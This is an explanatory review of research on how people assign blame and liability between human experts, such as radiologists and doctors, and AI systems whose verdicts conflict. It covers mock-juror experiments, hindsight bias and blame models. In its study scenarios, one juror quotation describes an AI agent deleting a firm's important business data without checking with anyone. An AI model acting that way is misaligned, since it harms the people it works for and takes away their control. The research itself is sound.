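# How people judge human experts against AI systems when their verdicts conflict, and how explanations shift blame between them

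## What happens when an expert and an AI disagree, and what researchers measure

When a human expert and an AI system disagree, other people often have to decide which to believe and, if somebody gets hurt, whom to hold responsible. Psychologists, legal scholars and medical researchers study how people make those decisions. Much of their work concerns radiology, the reading of medical images, where hospitals have adopted AI more than in other areas of medicine.

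In an experiment described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist. In the story, a 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms, and doctors order a CT scan to check for bleeding in the brain. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed and reports the scan as clear. Doctors then give the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and is dangerous to anyone who is bleeding. The patient did have a bleed, suffers irreversible brain damage and sues the radiologist.

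The radiologist and the AI are in a verdict conflict because they reached different conclusions about the same question. The radiologist overrides the AI by rejecting its flag.

### Deciding and judging

The radiologist is a decision-maker, who receives the AI's output and has to act. The jurors are observers, who judge the radiologist or the AI but don't make the decision. Patients and voters are often observers too.

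Radiologists and jurors answer different questions from different information. A radiologist has to decide whether a scan shows blood, while a juror already knows there was blood and has to decide whether a careful doctor would have seen it. Someone could ignore an AI's advice in their own work and condemn a doctor for doing the same without contradicting themselves. So a result about jurors can't be applied to radiologists without a further experiment on radiologists.

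The two groups probably affect each other. In *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Penn State's account of the brain scan experiment, study co-author Grayson Baird argues that radiologists have reason to go along with AI because wrongly disagreeing with it will count against them later, and that patients then undergo needless follow-up tests. He may well be right, but his claim is about decision-makers, and all the experiment's participants were observers.

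### Blame, liability, trust and reliance

Blame is how much an observer holds someone at fault for a bad outcome, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen told participants about a farmer who skips flood protection for her workers' lodgings, and asked how blameworthy she was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). They asked about negligence and deserved punishment separately because the answers can differ.

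A liability judgement answers a legal question. Bernstein's jurors said yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A malpractice claim also requires that the doctor owed the patient a duty and that breaching it caused an injury. Experimenters tend to settle most of these points in advance. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, told participants that nobody disputed causation and that they only had to decide whether the doctor's conduct was reasonable.

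Blame and liability differ most visibly when people can blame the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 36% of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to a generative AI system, although under American tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay anybody. The jurors had to divide 100% of the fault among the parties, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) instead reports separate ratings for the user and the AI, which can both be high. Whether a study finds that blame "shifts" from a person to a machine may therefore depend on which format it uses.

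Trust is a person's stated confidence in an expert or a system, while reliance is what the person does with the advice in each case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, argues for keeping them separate, partly because someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Researchers can observe reliance in experiments where participants make decisions with an adviser's help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answered each of 30 problems and could change their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. The "switch rate" is the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

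Suppose someone disagrees with the AI ten times and switches to its answer six times, a rate of 60%. That rate doesn't show whether switching was wise. If the AI was wrong in four cases and the person switched in three of them, over-reliance is 75%. If the AI was right in the other six and the person held out in three, under-reliance is 50%, so the same person can make both errors. Much of the argument over whether people are too suspicious of algorithms (algorithm aversion) or accept their output with too little checking (automation deference) depends on which of these errors a study could detect.

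### Four cases, and how often each occurs

There are four possible cases, depending on what the expert did and whether the AI was right. The counts below come from *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025), which compared the verdicts of three commercial AI services with those of hospital radiologists on 3,409 brain scans taken in Moscow between 2022 and 2024. The radiologists could see the AI's output. The counts include both scans that the AI flagged and scans that it passed as clear.

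| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert accepts the AI's verdict** | Both correct: 3,055 scans | Both wrong: 0 scans |
| **Expert overrides the AI's verdict** | Expert wrong, as in the brain scan case: 16 scans | Expert corrects the machine: 338 scans |

The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 354 of the Russian scans, and the radiologists were right on 338 of them. Of the 305 scans that the AI flagged and a radiologist called clear, 293 were false alarms and 12 showed a real bleed. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, found something similar in Britain, where the software flagged 165 of 1,315 head scans and the auditing radiologists rejected 69 of the flags. With tools like these, overriding a flag is an ordinary part of a radiologist's job. The Russian scans date from December 2024 or earlier and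 the British ones from January 2024 or earlier, and a more accurate system would change the proportions.

The zero may be unreliable because the two experts who fixed the correct answer for each Moscow scan could see both the AI's result and the radiologist's report, and they were least likely to notice errors common to both. "Accepts" is also too strong a word. Consulting the AI was optional, so it means only that the radiologist's report matched the AI's verdict. Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, separated the two situations by giving participants one doctor who already agreed with a computer aid and another who followed it against his own opinion, so only the second had a conflict to resolve.

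Most research on observers focuses on the bottom left cell, where the AI caught what the expert missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, which suggested that observers see a radiologist in this position as more culpable.

### Judging with the answer in hand

A court would hear about, at most, the 12 bleeds that radiologists in Moscow missed when they overrode the AI. Nobody sues over the 293 false alarms they correctly dismissed. A juror therefore judges an override knowing how it ended, but without seeing the hundreds that went well.

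Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to exaggerate how predictable it was. In the related outcome bias, knowing the outcome changes how good the decision looks. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) found both among 191 Dutch doctors. The doctors read accounts of the care given to a patient with abdominal pain that were identical except for the ending. When the patient did badly, 44% called the care adequate, compared with 88% when the patient did well and 84% when no ending was given. The estimated chance of a bad outcome was 15% with no ending and 32% with a bad one. A headache case in which the care was excellent produced no such gap, so the bias may be strongest when the quality of care is debatable.

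Radiologists are especially exposed to second-guessing because their images are kept and can be reread. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a study in which reviewers reread the earlier mammograms of women who later had breast cancer. The reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% when reading blind and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. Brady puts radiologists' everyday error rate at 3 to 5%. He stresses that a miss is not in itself negligence, but thinks this is hard to explain to jurors once someone has shown them the spot.

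The law asks jurors to judge a defendant on what was knowable before the injury. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this by asking them whether a city should pay a bridge operator through the winter. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the expense makes sense if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 10%. Of the participants who decided beforehand, 24% would have hired the operator. Of those who heard the evidence as a trial after a flood, 57% held that the city should have. A judge's warning about hindsight made no detectable difference (56% with it, 58% without), but with about 25 people in each of those two groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

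Kneer and Skoczen took seriously the objection that a flood is some evidence that floods were likely, so learning from it is not a mistake. When they showed some participants both outcomes side by side, the gap between judgments of the lucky and the unlucky agent shrank a great deal, which suggests that people themselves don't think the outcome should count for so much. Of the remedies they tried, the best was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. In their data, a bad outcome made the harm seem more foreseeable, which made the agent seem more negligent and so increased blame. The outcome affected punishment more directly.

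### How a vignette experiment works

Most of these findings come from vignette experiments, in which people read randomly assigned versions of a short story and rate what happened. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) is one example. In its story, a woman has ovarian cancer. An AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large, and her doctor either accepts or rejects the recommendation. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

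Random assignment makes the four groups alike on average in age, politics, experience of hospitals and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the ratings differ more than chance would produce, the change in the story caused the difference. This protection weakens when people leave the sample afterwards. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and the final groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, so some versions evidently lost more readers than others. They rightly checked the results with everyone included, and report that they hold.

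The patient comes to harm in every version, because there is no lawsuit without harm. The AI was therefore wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and right whenever the doctor rejected it. The experiment covers only two of the four cells in the table, so it cannot separate the effect of the doctor following the AI from the effect of the AI being wrong.

To compare ratings across studies, researchers use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). In ratings Tobia and colleagues collected in March 2020, readers gave the doctor who accepted a standard-dose recommendation an average of 5.77, and the doctor who rejected one 3.87. The pooled standard deviation was about 1.67, so d = (5.77 − 3.87) / 1.67 = 1.14. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Assuming bell-shaped ratings, a random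 reader of the "accept" version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the "reject" version about four times in five. When Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023, the gap between the averages was 0.71 points, down from 1.90.

The appropriate measure for yes-or-no answers is the difference in percentage points. The Dutch doctors' 88% and 44%, for example, are 44 points apart. A ratio of the same numbers can give a different impression. Penn State described Bernstein's jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already in view. The underlying figures were 74.7% and 52.9%, a difference of 22 points and a ratio of 1.41.

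### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal scholars had argued that because malpractice law favours standard care, a doctor who follows an AI's advice to use an unusual treatment takes on extra risk. Their argument concerns what jurors should do if they apply the doctrine, so it can be sound as law even if actual jurors judge differently. Tobia and colleagues turned this account and three rivals into predicted patterns of ratings, and participants' answers fitted one of the rivals better.

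Vignette experiments show what causes a change in judgement within the story, but they leave out the opposing expert witnesses of a real trial and, usually, the deliberation among jurors. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, listed the inability to predict real-world outcomes among the limits of the brain scan experiment. Often there is no other evidence, because most malpractice claims settle out of court and off the public record. But settlements depend on what lawyers expect a jury to decide, so mock verdicts are still somewhat relevant to them.

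In advice experiments, participants make the decision themselves and researchers know the right answer, so they can count cases of over-reliance and under-reliance. These experiments don't measure blame, and a participant who gets a test problem wrong doesn't have to face an injured patient.

Records from practice, like the Moscow scans, show how often each case arises with real patients and working doctors, but it is hard to tell from them why. The Moscow radiologists had access to the AI's correct result for all 12 of the bleeds they missed, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues could say only that the radiologists did not use it "for unknown reasons".

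Researchers use interviews and focus groups to study those reasons. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors in England and Wales one case history with three different endings (a suicide, a homicide, no incident) to discuss. Such discussions can bring out considerations that a seven-point scale cannot capture, but a handful of groups cannot establish how common any of them is.

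## How people divide blame between a person and a machine

The jurors in Bernstein's brain scan experiment could only decide for or against the radiologist. Most real failures also involve a machine, the company that built it and the employer that bought it, and observers may want to blame several of them at once. Researchers use three main accounts of how people divide the blame. The accounts' predictions match in many cases, so the most useful experiments test cases where they differ.

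### Three accounts of blame

The path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published in 2014, sets out the questions an observer works through before blaming anyone. The observer notices that something has violated a norm, a shared expectation about how to behave, and asks who caused it. If somebody did, the observer asks whether they meant to. If so, blame depends on their reasons, so someone who smashes a car window to rescue a child gets less blame than a thief. If not, blame depends on whether they had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so.

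When an expert and an AI disagree, any resulting harm is nearly always unintentional. A radiologist who misses a bleed didn't mean to hurt the patient, so under the path model, blame depends on whether a radiologist should have caught the bleed and could have.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this branch on their mock jurors, who read about harms such as a scam that used a cloned voice. They used the model to rank the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI, but not the AI itself. A party that didn't cause the harm ranked at the bottom. Parties that caused it by accident ranked higher if they had either an obligation or the capacity to prevent it, and higher still if they had both. The ranking predicted the order of blame well. Jurors gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of 381 pairs, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. The model predicted the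 amounts poorly. It implies that two parties with identical answers to every question should get similar shares, but jurors put such parties within ten points of each other in only 37% of 287 pairs, against 27% by chance.

On the perceived-autonomy account, people hold an agent responsible to the extent that it seems to have acted freely. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, give the example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the mechanics got less blame than the executives who had pressured them. An AI system works within instructions, training data and safety limits that other people chose, so observers may see it as similar to the mechanics and look for a person who had more freedom. The account also implies that a machine that seems to act on its own should get more blame. According to Neuroscience News' *When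 robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, a humanlike appearance and apparent awareness of its situation are among the cues that make people see a machine this way.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. Part of Elish's point is that this can be unfair, because the operator may have had very little control over what went wrong.

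If an AI makes an error that its human supervisor had almost no chance of catching, the supervisor should get little blame under the path model, because they could hardly have prevented the harm. Under Elish's account, the supervisor gets the blame anyway. Under the autonomy account, the supervisor's blame depends on how much freedom the AI seems to have had. If the person and the AI made the same mistake and could equally have prevented it, the path model gives no reason to blame either one more, but under the other two accounts the person gets more of the blame.

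*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* tested a case close to the supervisor's. Participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This is the most direct support for the crumple zone in these experiments. The result is compatible with the path model, since a driver with reduced ability still has some, but it suggests that people don't reduce blame enough when someone has lost control.

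### Two drivers in one car

The best-known experiments on shared control are old by the standards of this field. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, collected the data for their first two studies in 2017, when few people had used an automated car. Each car in their stories had a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, whose job was to watch and step in if the primary driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and the car always killed a pedestrian.

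There were two kinds of crash. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was correctly keeping to the lane when the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. A bad intervention is a wrong override, so a human who makes one is like the radiologist who dismissed a correct flag. A human who misses an intervention is like a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong answer.

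In the first study, 786 people rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, using separate scales from 0 to 100. After a bad intervention, the driver who made the mistake scored 64 points higher than the driver who had been right. Human drivers scored 2 points higher than machine drivers, but this difference was not statistically significant after Awad and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. So when the two drivers disagreed and one was plainly wrong, people blamed the one who was wrong, whether human or machine.

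After a missed intervention, where both drivers had erred, the human scored 17 points higher than the machine. Most of the gap seems to come from people judging the machine more leniently. A machine that was the primary driver averaged 68 with a machine as backup and 57 with a person as backup, although it had done the same thing. As the secondary driver alongside a person, it averaged 53. In the second study, a machine that drove alone averaged 76. So people were quite willing to blame a machine, but less so when they could also blame a human. This fits half of Elish's metaphor, in that the system gets some protection, but these ratings don't show that the human is blamed more as a result.

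The gap was also much smaller in the best sample. It was 17 points in each of the first two studies and 11 in the fourth, which presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article. When Awad and colleagues repeated the newspaper version with 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population, the gap was 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. They stress that 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more, but the subgroups overlap (a retired, married woman is in at least three), so this is weaker evidence than it seems. They also predict that juries will tend to let carmakers off when both driver and car make mistakes, and suggest that federal safety rules may have to compensate, but such a small gap is thin support for that.

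In missed interventions, where both drivers broke a norm, being the last driver to act made little difference. It lowered ratings by 7 points in one study and moved them by less than 2 in the other four. Earlier research, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reviews, shows that people usually treat the event closest to the outcome as more of a cause, though this preference nearly disappears if only the earlier agent broke a norm. The small effect in missed interventions fits poorly with explanations of the crumple zone that rely on the human being the last to act.

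Awad and colleagues do not settle why people blame humans and machines differently. They suggest that people find a voluntary human act a more satisfying explanation than a physical cause, and may be unsure which kind of cause a self-driving car is.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

In the stories Nyilasy and colleagues used, a two-member team at a bank processes loans, and an internal audit finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The stories don't indicate which member was at fault, leaving out the information that had mattered most in the car experiments. One member is always a human employee, and the other is either a colleague or an AI system. Participants divided responsibility between the two with a single slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number means more responsibility for the employee. Some participants judged the employee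 from outside, and others imagined being the employee.

| Study and participants | Whom they judged | Human's share beside an AI | Human's share beside a colleague | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (302) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Study 2 (602), serious harm | Another employee | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| Study 2, minor harm | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Study 3 (296) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
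| Study 4 (601) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Study 4 | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper gives the 65.6 as 64.6 elsewhere, which would make the largest gap 13.2. With either figure, the direction is the same in all six comparisons, and the effect hardly depended on how serious the harm was. People who imagined working with a colleague assigned themselves less than half the blame in all three studies. Those who imagined working with an AI assigned themselves more than half in two of the three, even though people usually want to avoid blame.

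People disagreed more than the averages show. In the serious-harm stories of Study 2, the standard deviation was 10.8 points when the partner was a colleague and 22.7 when it was an AI. Most people apparently set the slider near the middle for two colleagues, as someone with no information would. With an AI partner, some people put nearly all the blame on the employee, while others put a lot on the machine.

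Nyilasy and colleagues think perceived autonomy explains the shift. In Study 2 they asked participants, again using sliders, which team member had more autonomy. The employee averaged about 70 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a human colleague. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the shift ran through perceived autonomy. Having an AI partner added about 12 points to the responsibility participants assigned to the human, and about 5 of those points ran through perceived autonomy.

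They also tested two other explanations. Participants beside an AI didn't feel a greater threat to their self-worth. They saw less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague (3.6 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale), but how much mind they saw didn't predict how they set the responsibility slider.

The evidence for the mediation result is weaker than for the main effect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, on a similar slider, so someone who had just blamed the employee may have called the employee more autonomous to be consistent. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to see the AI as free or constrained. They also didn't preregister the studies, meaning they didn't publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis beforehand. The lack of preregistration matters more for the choice of explanation than for the main effect, which appeared four times.

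A better test would vary the machine's freedom directly. Some of Nguyen's jurors mentioned the AI's freedom in explaining their verdicts, much as the autonomy account would predict. One gave an AI agent 65% of the fault for a firm's lost data "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another juror gave the agent 35% in the same case because "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

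Nyilasy and colleagues say that participants had no reason to favour either team member and should on average have split the responsibility evenly. That is debatable, because someone might reasonably assume that an employee who works with an AI has a duty to check its output, while two colleagues have the same duty to check each other. On this reading, participants were considering obligation, as in the path model, and autonomy only partly explains how they divided responsibility.

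### Experiments that found no difference

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found instead that people blame humans and machines in similar ways. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously and both contributed to a harm. Some agents violated a norm and others conformed to one. In the first two studies, people blamed the violators more, and by a similar amount whether the violator was human or machine. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, and this pattern was also the same for humans and machines.

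These findings fit the path model, in which people consider the violation first and the kind of agent matters only through later questions such as capacity. They also agree with half of what the car experiments found, that Awad's participants blamed whichever driver was wrong when only one was. The two sets of results conflict when comparing the agents' actions doesn't settle who is to blame. With 628 people across three studies, Meier and colleagues could easily have missed a gap as small as the 2.6 points in Awad's national sample, but they would probably have noticed one of 17 points.

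Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied how people assign responsibility for bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. They took 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, in which a program called COMPAS had scored the defendant's risk from 1 to 10. They turned scores of 1 to 5 into advice to grant bail and higher scores into advice to deny it. One experiment compared AI and human advisers, and another compared AI and human decision-makers, with 200 participants in each. Awad and colleagues mention the suspicion that judges lean on such scores to reduce their own responsibility.

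In this study, Lima and colleagues measured eight meanings of "responsible" separately. Some concern what happened, such as whether the agent caused the outcome, deserves blame or praise for it, or should compensate those it harmed. Others concern duties and powers, such as whether the agent should make sure that somebody protects the defendant's rights, whether protecting them is its own task, and whether it has the authority and the skills to do so. Participants assigned the AI and the human similar amounts of blame, causal responsibility and liability, but assigned the human considerably more of the duties and powers. They also expected both to justify their decisions. In later experiments, however, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that making an AI explainable didn't change how much people blamed it.

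This is a problem for the path model. If blame for an accidental harm depends on obligation and capacity, an agent with less of both should get less blame, but the AI did not get less. People may apply the model loosely to machines, or they may call an AI blameworthy in the way that a storm is to blame for a power cut. Awad and colleagues raise that possibility about their own ratings. The results on liability also suggest it, because people said that the AI should compensate victims about as much as a human should, even though an AI has nothing to pay with.

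### Blame for companies, hospitals and victims

Blame can also go to parties outside the pair. Nguyen's jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. They then learned that the law can't assign fault to an AI, and divided the fault again among the other three. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors initially gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

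Nguyen and colleagues examined 97 verdicts in which a juror blamed the AI. In 73% of them, after the AI's share was redistributed, the company ended up with less than its own share plus the AI's. Much of this was proportional scaling, which needn't mean that the juror thought worse of the user or the victim. In 27%, the company fell below even its proportional share, and the excess went to the user alone in 13 verdicts, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in 3. Elish's account predicts that the nearest operator will absorb the excess. Users often did, but victims, who weren't operating anything, absorbed it nearly as often.

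Hospitals are in a different position because patients can complain about them and sue them. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people, nearly all British, to react to an adverse event (an injury caused by medical care rather than disease) involving an AI, a human doctor, or both working together. On average, participants rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.80 when only the AI was involved, 5.10 when a doctor and an AI were, and 4.67 when only a doctor was. The gap between the AI-only and doctor-only ratings is about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Participants were also more likely to say they would complain or take legal action when an AI was involved.

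The second study, with 602 people, varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes the three arrangements. In "autonomous" collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has a limited oversight role. In "sequential" collaboration, the AI produces an output, which the doctor then reviews or builds on. In "interactive" collaboration, the doctor combines the AI's input with an independent assessment.

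| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Doctor and AI, autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Doctor and AI, sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Doctor and AI, interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

A doctor who only oversaw the AI or reviewed its output didn't significantly protect the hospital compared with using the AI alone. A doctor who made an independent assessment brought the hospital's responsibility back to about the level for a doctor without AI. The result for legal action was less clear, because the average with an independent assessment fell between those for the AI alone and a doctor without AI, and didn't differ reliably from either.

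Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, thinks people react badly because they doubt that an AI can diagnose their particular condition. The path model offers another explanation. A hospital chooses how much checking its patients get, so letting an AI work with little supervision looks like neglecting a duty it could have met. Neither explanation covers blame for the doctor, and Choi and colleagues' ratings all concern the hospital. When the hospital's responsibility fell in the interactive case, the blame may have moved to the doctor or gone away. If it moved, the arrangement that protects the hospital would be a good example of a crumple zone.

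### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in what participants knew about the mistake and in what the researchers compared.

| Experiment | What participants knew | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, bad intervention | Which driver was wrong | Two drivers of one car | Blame follows the error |
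| Awad and colleagues, missed intervention | Both drivers were wrong | Two drivers of one car | More blame for the human |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | The team was at fault, but not which member | A human's share beside an AI and beside a colleague | More responsibility for the human beside an AI |
| Meier and colleagues | Which agent violated a norm | Human and machine acting autonomously | Blame follows the violation |
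| Lima and colleagues | What the adviser or judge did and how it turned out | An AI and a human in the same job | Equal blame, but more duties for the human |

When a story makes clear who erred, people use that information, and whether the agent is human has little effect. When it doesn't, they rely on assumptions about who is normally in charge, which lead them to blame the machine less. Lima and colleagues didn't ask participants to divide blame between two parties, so their AI, like Awad's fully automated car, had no human partner to share it. This reading reconciles most of the results, but it can't explain why people blame a machine less when they know that both parties erred.

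The machine's role may help explain the difference. Meier's agents acted autonomously, so neither was responsible for the other, while Nyilasy's employees worked with an AI that participants probably saw as a tool. But supervision can't fully explain it, because Awad's participants blamed the machine less than the human even when the machine was the supervisor.

The answer format is another likely cause. Suppose an observer rates blame on separate scales, giving a doctor 60 out of 100 and an AI 40. A new detail then makes the AI look worse, which raises its rating to 60 but leaves the doctor's unchanged. If the observer had to divide 100% between them instead, the doctor's share would fall from 60% to 50%, and blame would seem to have shifted from the doctor to the AI.

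Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found this kind of difference in studies of AI systems that had done something plainly wrong, such as showing violent videos to small children. When participants divided up 100% of the responsibility, those who saw more of a mind in the AI put more on the AI and less on the company that made it. When participants instead rated each party from 1 to 7, giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film still raised its blame but didn't lower anyone else's. The evidence from dividing up responsibility is fragile because it comes from one experiment with 101 participants, and its results reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only with the one-sided test Joo used.

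Joo's results also seem to contradict Nyilasy's finding that seeing a mind in the AI had no effect on responsibility. Part of the conflict may come from labels, since Joo counted the ability to "make intentional decisions" as a sign of mind, which is close to what Nyilasy and colleagues call autonomy. Nguyen and colleagues found only very weak correlations (about 0.1) between the fault jurors assigned to an AI and how much agency or feeling they saw in AI systems. But they asked about the systems the jurors used every day, which may have had little in common with the one in the story.

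Like a forced split, Nyilasy's single slider can't distinguish people who blame the employee more from people who only excuse the AI. Awad's experiments used separate ratings, and most of the change was in the ratings of the machine. If the same is true of the bank teams, people assign a larger share of the responsibility to an employee with an AI partner without thinking worse of the employee. The larger share matters to an employer who fires the most responsible person, but it shouldn't matter to a professional board that asks whether someone's conduct was acceptable.

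The age of the data explains less. Public experience with AI has changed greatly since Awad and colleagues collected their data in 2017, and they wondered whether the human–machine gap would survive that change. Nyilasy's results, published nine years after the data were collected, still show more blame for the human, while Meier's, published only a year before Nyilasy's, don't.

Of these stories, Awad's bad interventions most closely resemble a conflict between a doctor's verdict and an AI's, and they suggest that a doctor who wrongly overrides a correct AI will get most of the blame. The comparison is inexact because Awad's secondary driver overrode the other by swerving, a visible act that killed someone who would otherwise have lived. A radiologist who overrides an AI's flag reports the scan as clear, as they would have without the AI.

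## Mock jurors judging doctors who follow or reject an AI

American malpractice law compares a doctor with other competent doctors. A doctor who gives standard care, the treatment those doctors would normally give, is usually not liable even if the patient does badly. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) considered how this rule would apply when an AI recommends a treatment to the doctor. They worked through eight scenarios, covering every combination of whether the AI recommended standard care, whether the recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

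In four of the scenarios the patient recovers and has no reason to sue. In the other four the patient is injured, and the doctor faces liability in the two where the treatment was nonstandard. The AI's advice doesn't affect whether the doctor is liable. A doctor takes a risk by overriding an AI that recommends standard care, as HealthExec explained in its summary of the paper, but also by following an AI that recommends nonstandard care.

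So a cautious doctor should follow the AI only when it agrees with standard care. Price and colleagues, quoted in Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, called this using AI as a "confirmatory tool". They thought this was bad for patients, because an AI that is better than doctors will sometimes disagree with them, and doctors who fear a lawsuit will then ignore it.

Price and colleagues had to reason from general principles because there was essentially no case law on medical AI. They expected the law to change, with doctors able to defend an unusual treatment by pointing to the AI's advice well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting such advice. Gerke still recommended confirmatory use in October 2025, according to Medical Economics (2025), though she thought jurors might come to see following an AI as the reasonable choice.

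### Four ways to judge the same doctor

Tobia and colleagues tested how jurors would react to doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice. They used an ovarian cancer story that Price and colleagues had written without knowing the hypothesis, so Tobia's team had less room to shape the story to suit it. The standard dose in the story is 900 mg every three weeks and the nonstandard dose is 4,500 mg. The AI recommends one of these doses, and a doctor who rejects its recommendation gives the other.

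They considered four models of how jurors might judge. Under the follow-AI model, jurors favour a doctor who did what the AI recommended, whatever the dose. Under the follow-standard-care model, they favour a doctor who gave the usual dose, whatever the AI recommended. Price and colleagues read the law this way. Under the follow-both model, following the AI and giving the usual dose each help the doctor separately. Under the discretionary model, neither matters much, because jurors leave such decisions to doctors.

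| What happened | Dose given | What the doctor has in their favour | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised 900 mg, doctor accepted | 900 mg | The AI's advice and standard care | 5.77 |
| AI advised 4,500 mg, doctor accepted | 4,500 mg | The AI's advice only | 5.09 |
| AI advised 4,500 mg, doctor rejected | 900 mg | Standard care only | 4.55 |
| AI advised 900 mg, doctor rejected | 4,500 mg | Neither | 3.87 |

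Higher ratings mean participants found the decision more reasonable. The averages match the follow-both model closely. The two doctors who gave 900 mg caused the same harm, but the one with the AI's support scored 1.22 points higher. The two doctors who gave 4,500 mg were also 1.22 points apart. Giving standard care raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. So these participants gave the AI's advice nearly twice as much weight as standard care.

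Most participants seem to have cared about both the AI's recommendation and standard care. The averages alone can't show this, because they would look the same if half the participants had cared only about the AI and the other half only about standard care. But that split would have given the doctor who accepted the 4,500 mg recommendation many high ratings and many low ones, with few in between. Tobia and colleagues found a single peak in the ratings of all four versions. They also asked participants how important each factor had been, and 77% rated both at or above the midpoint of the scale.

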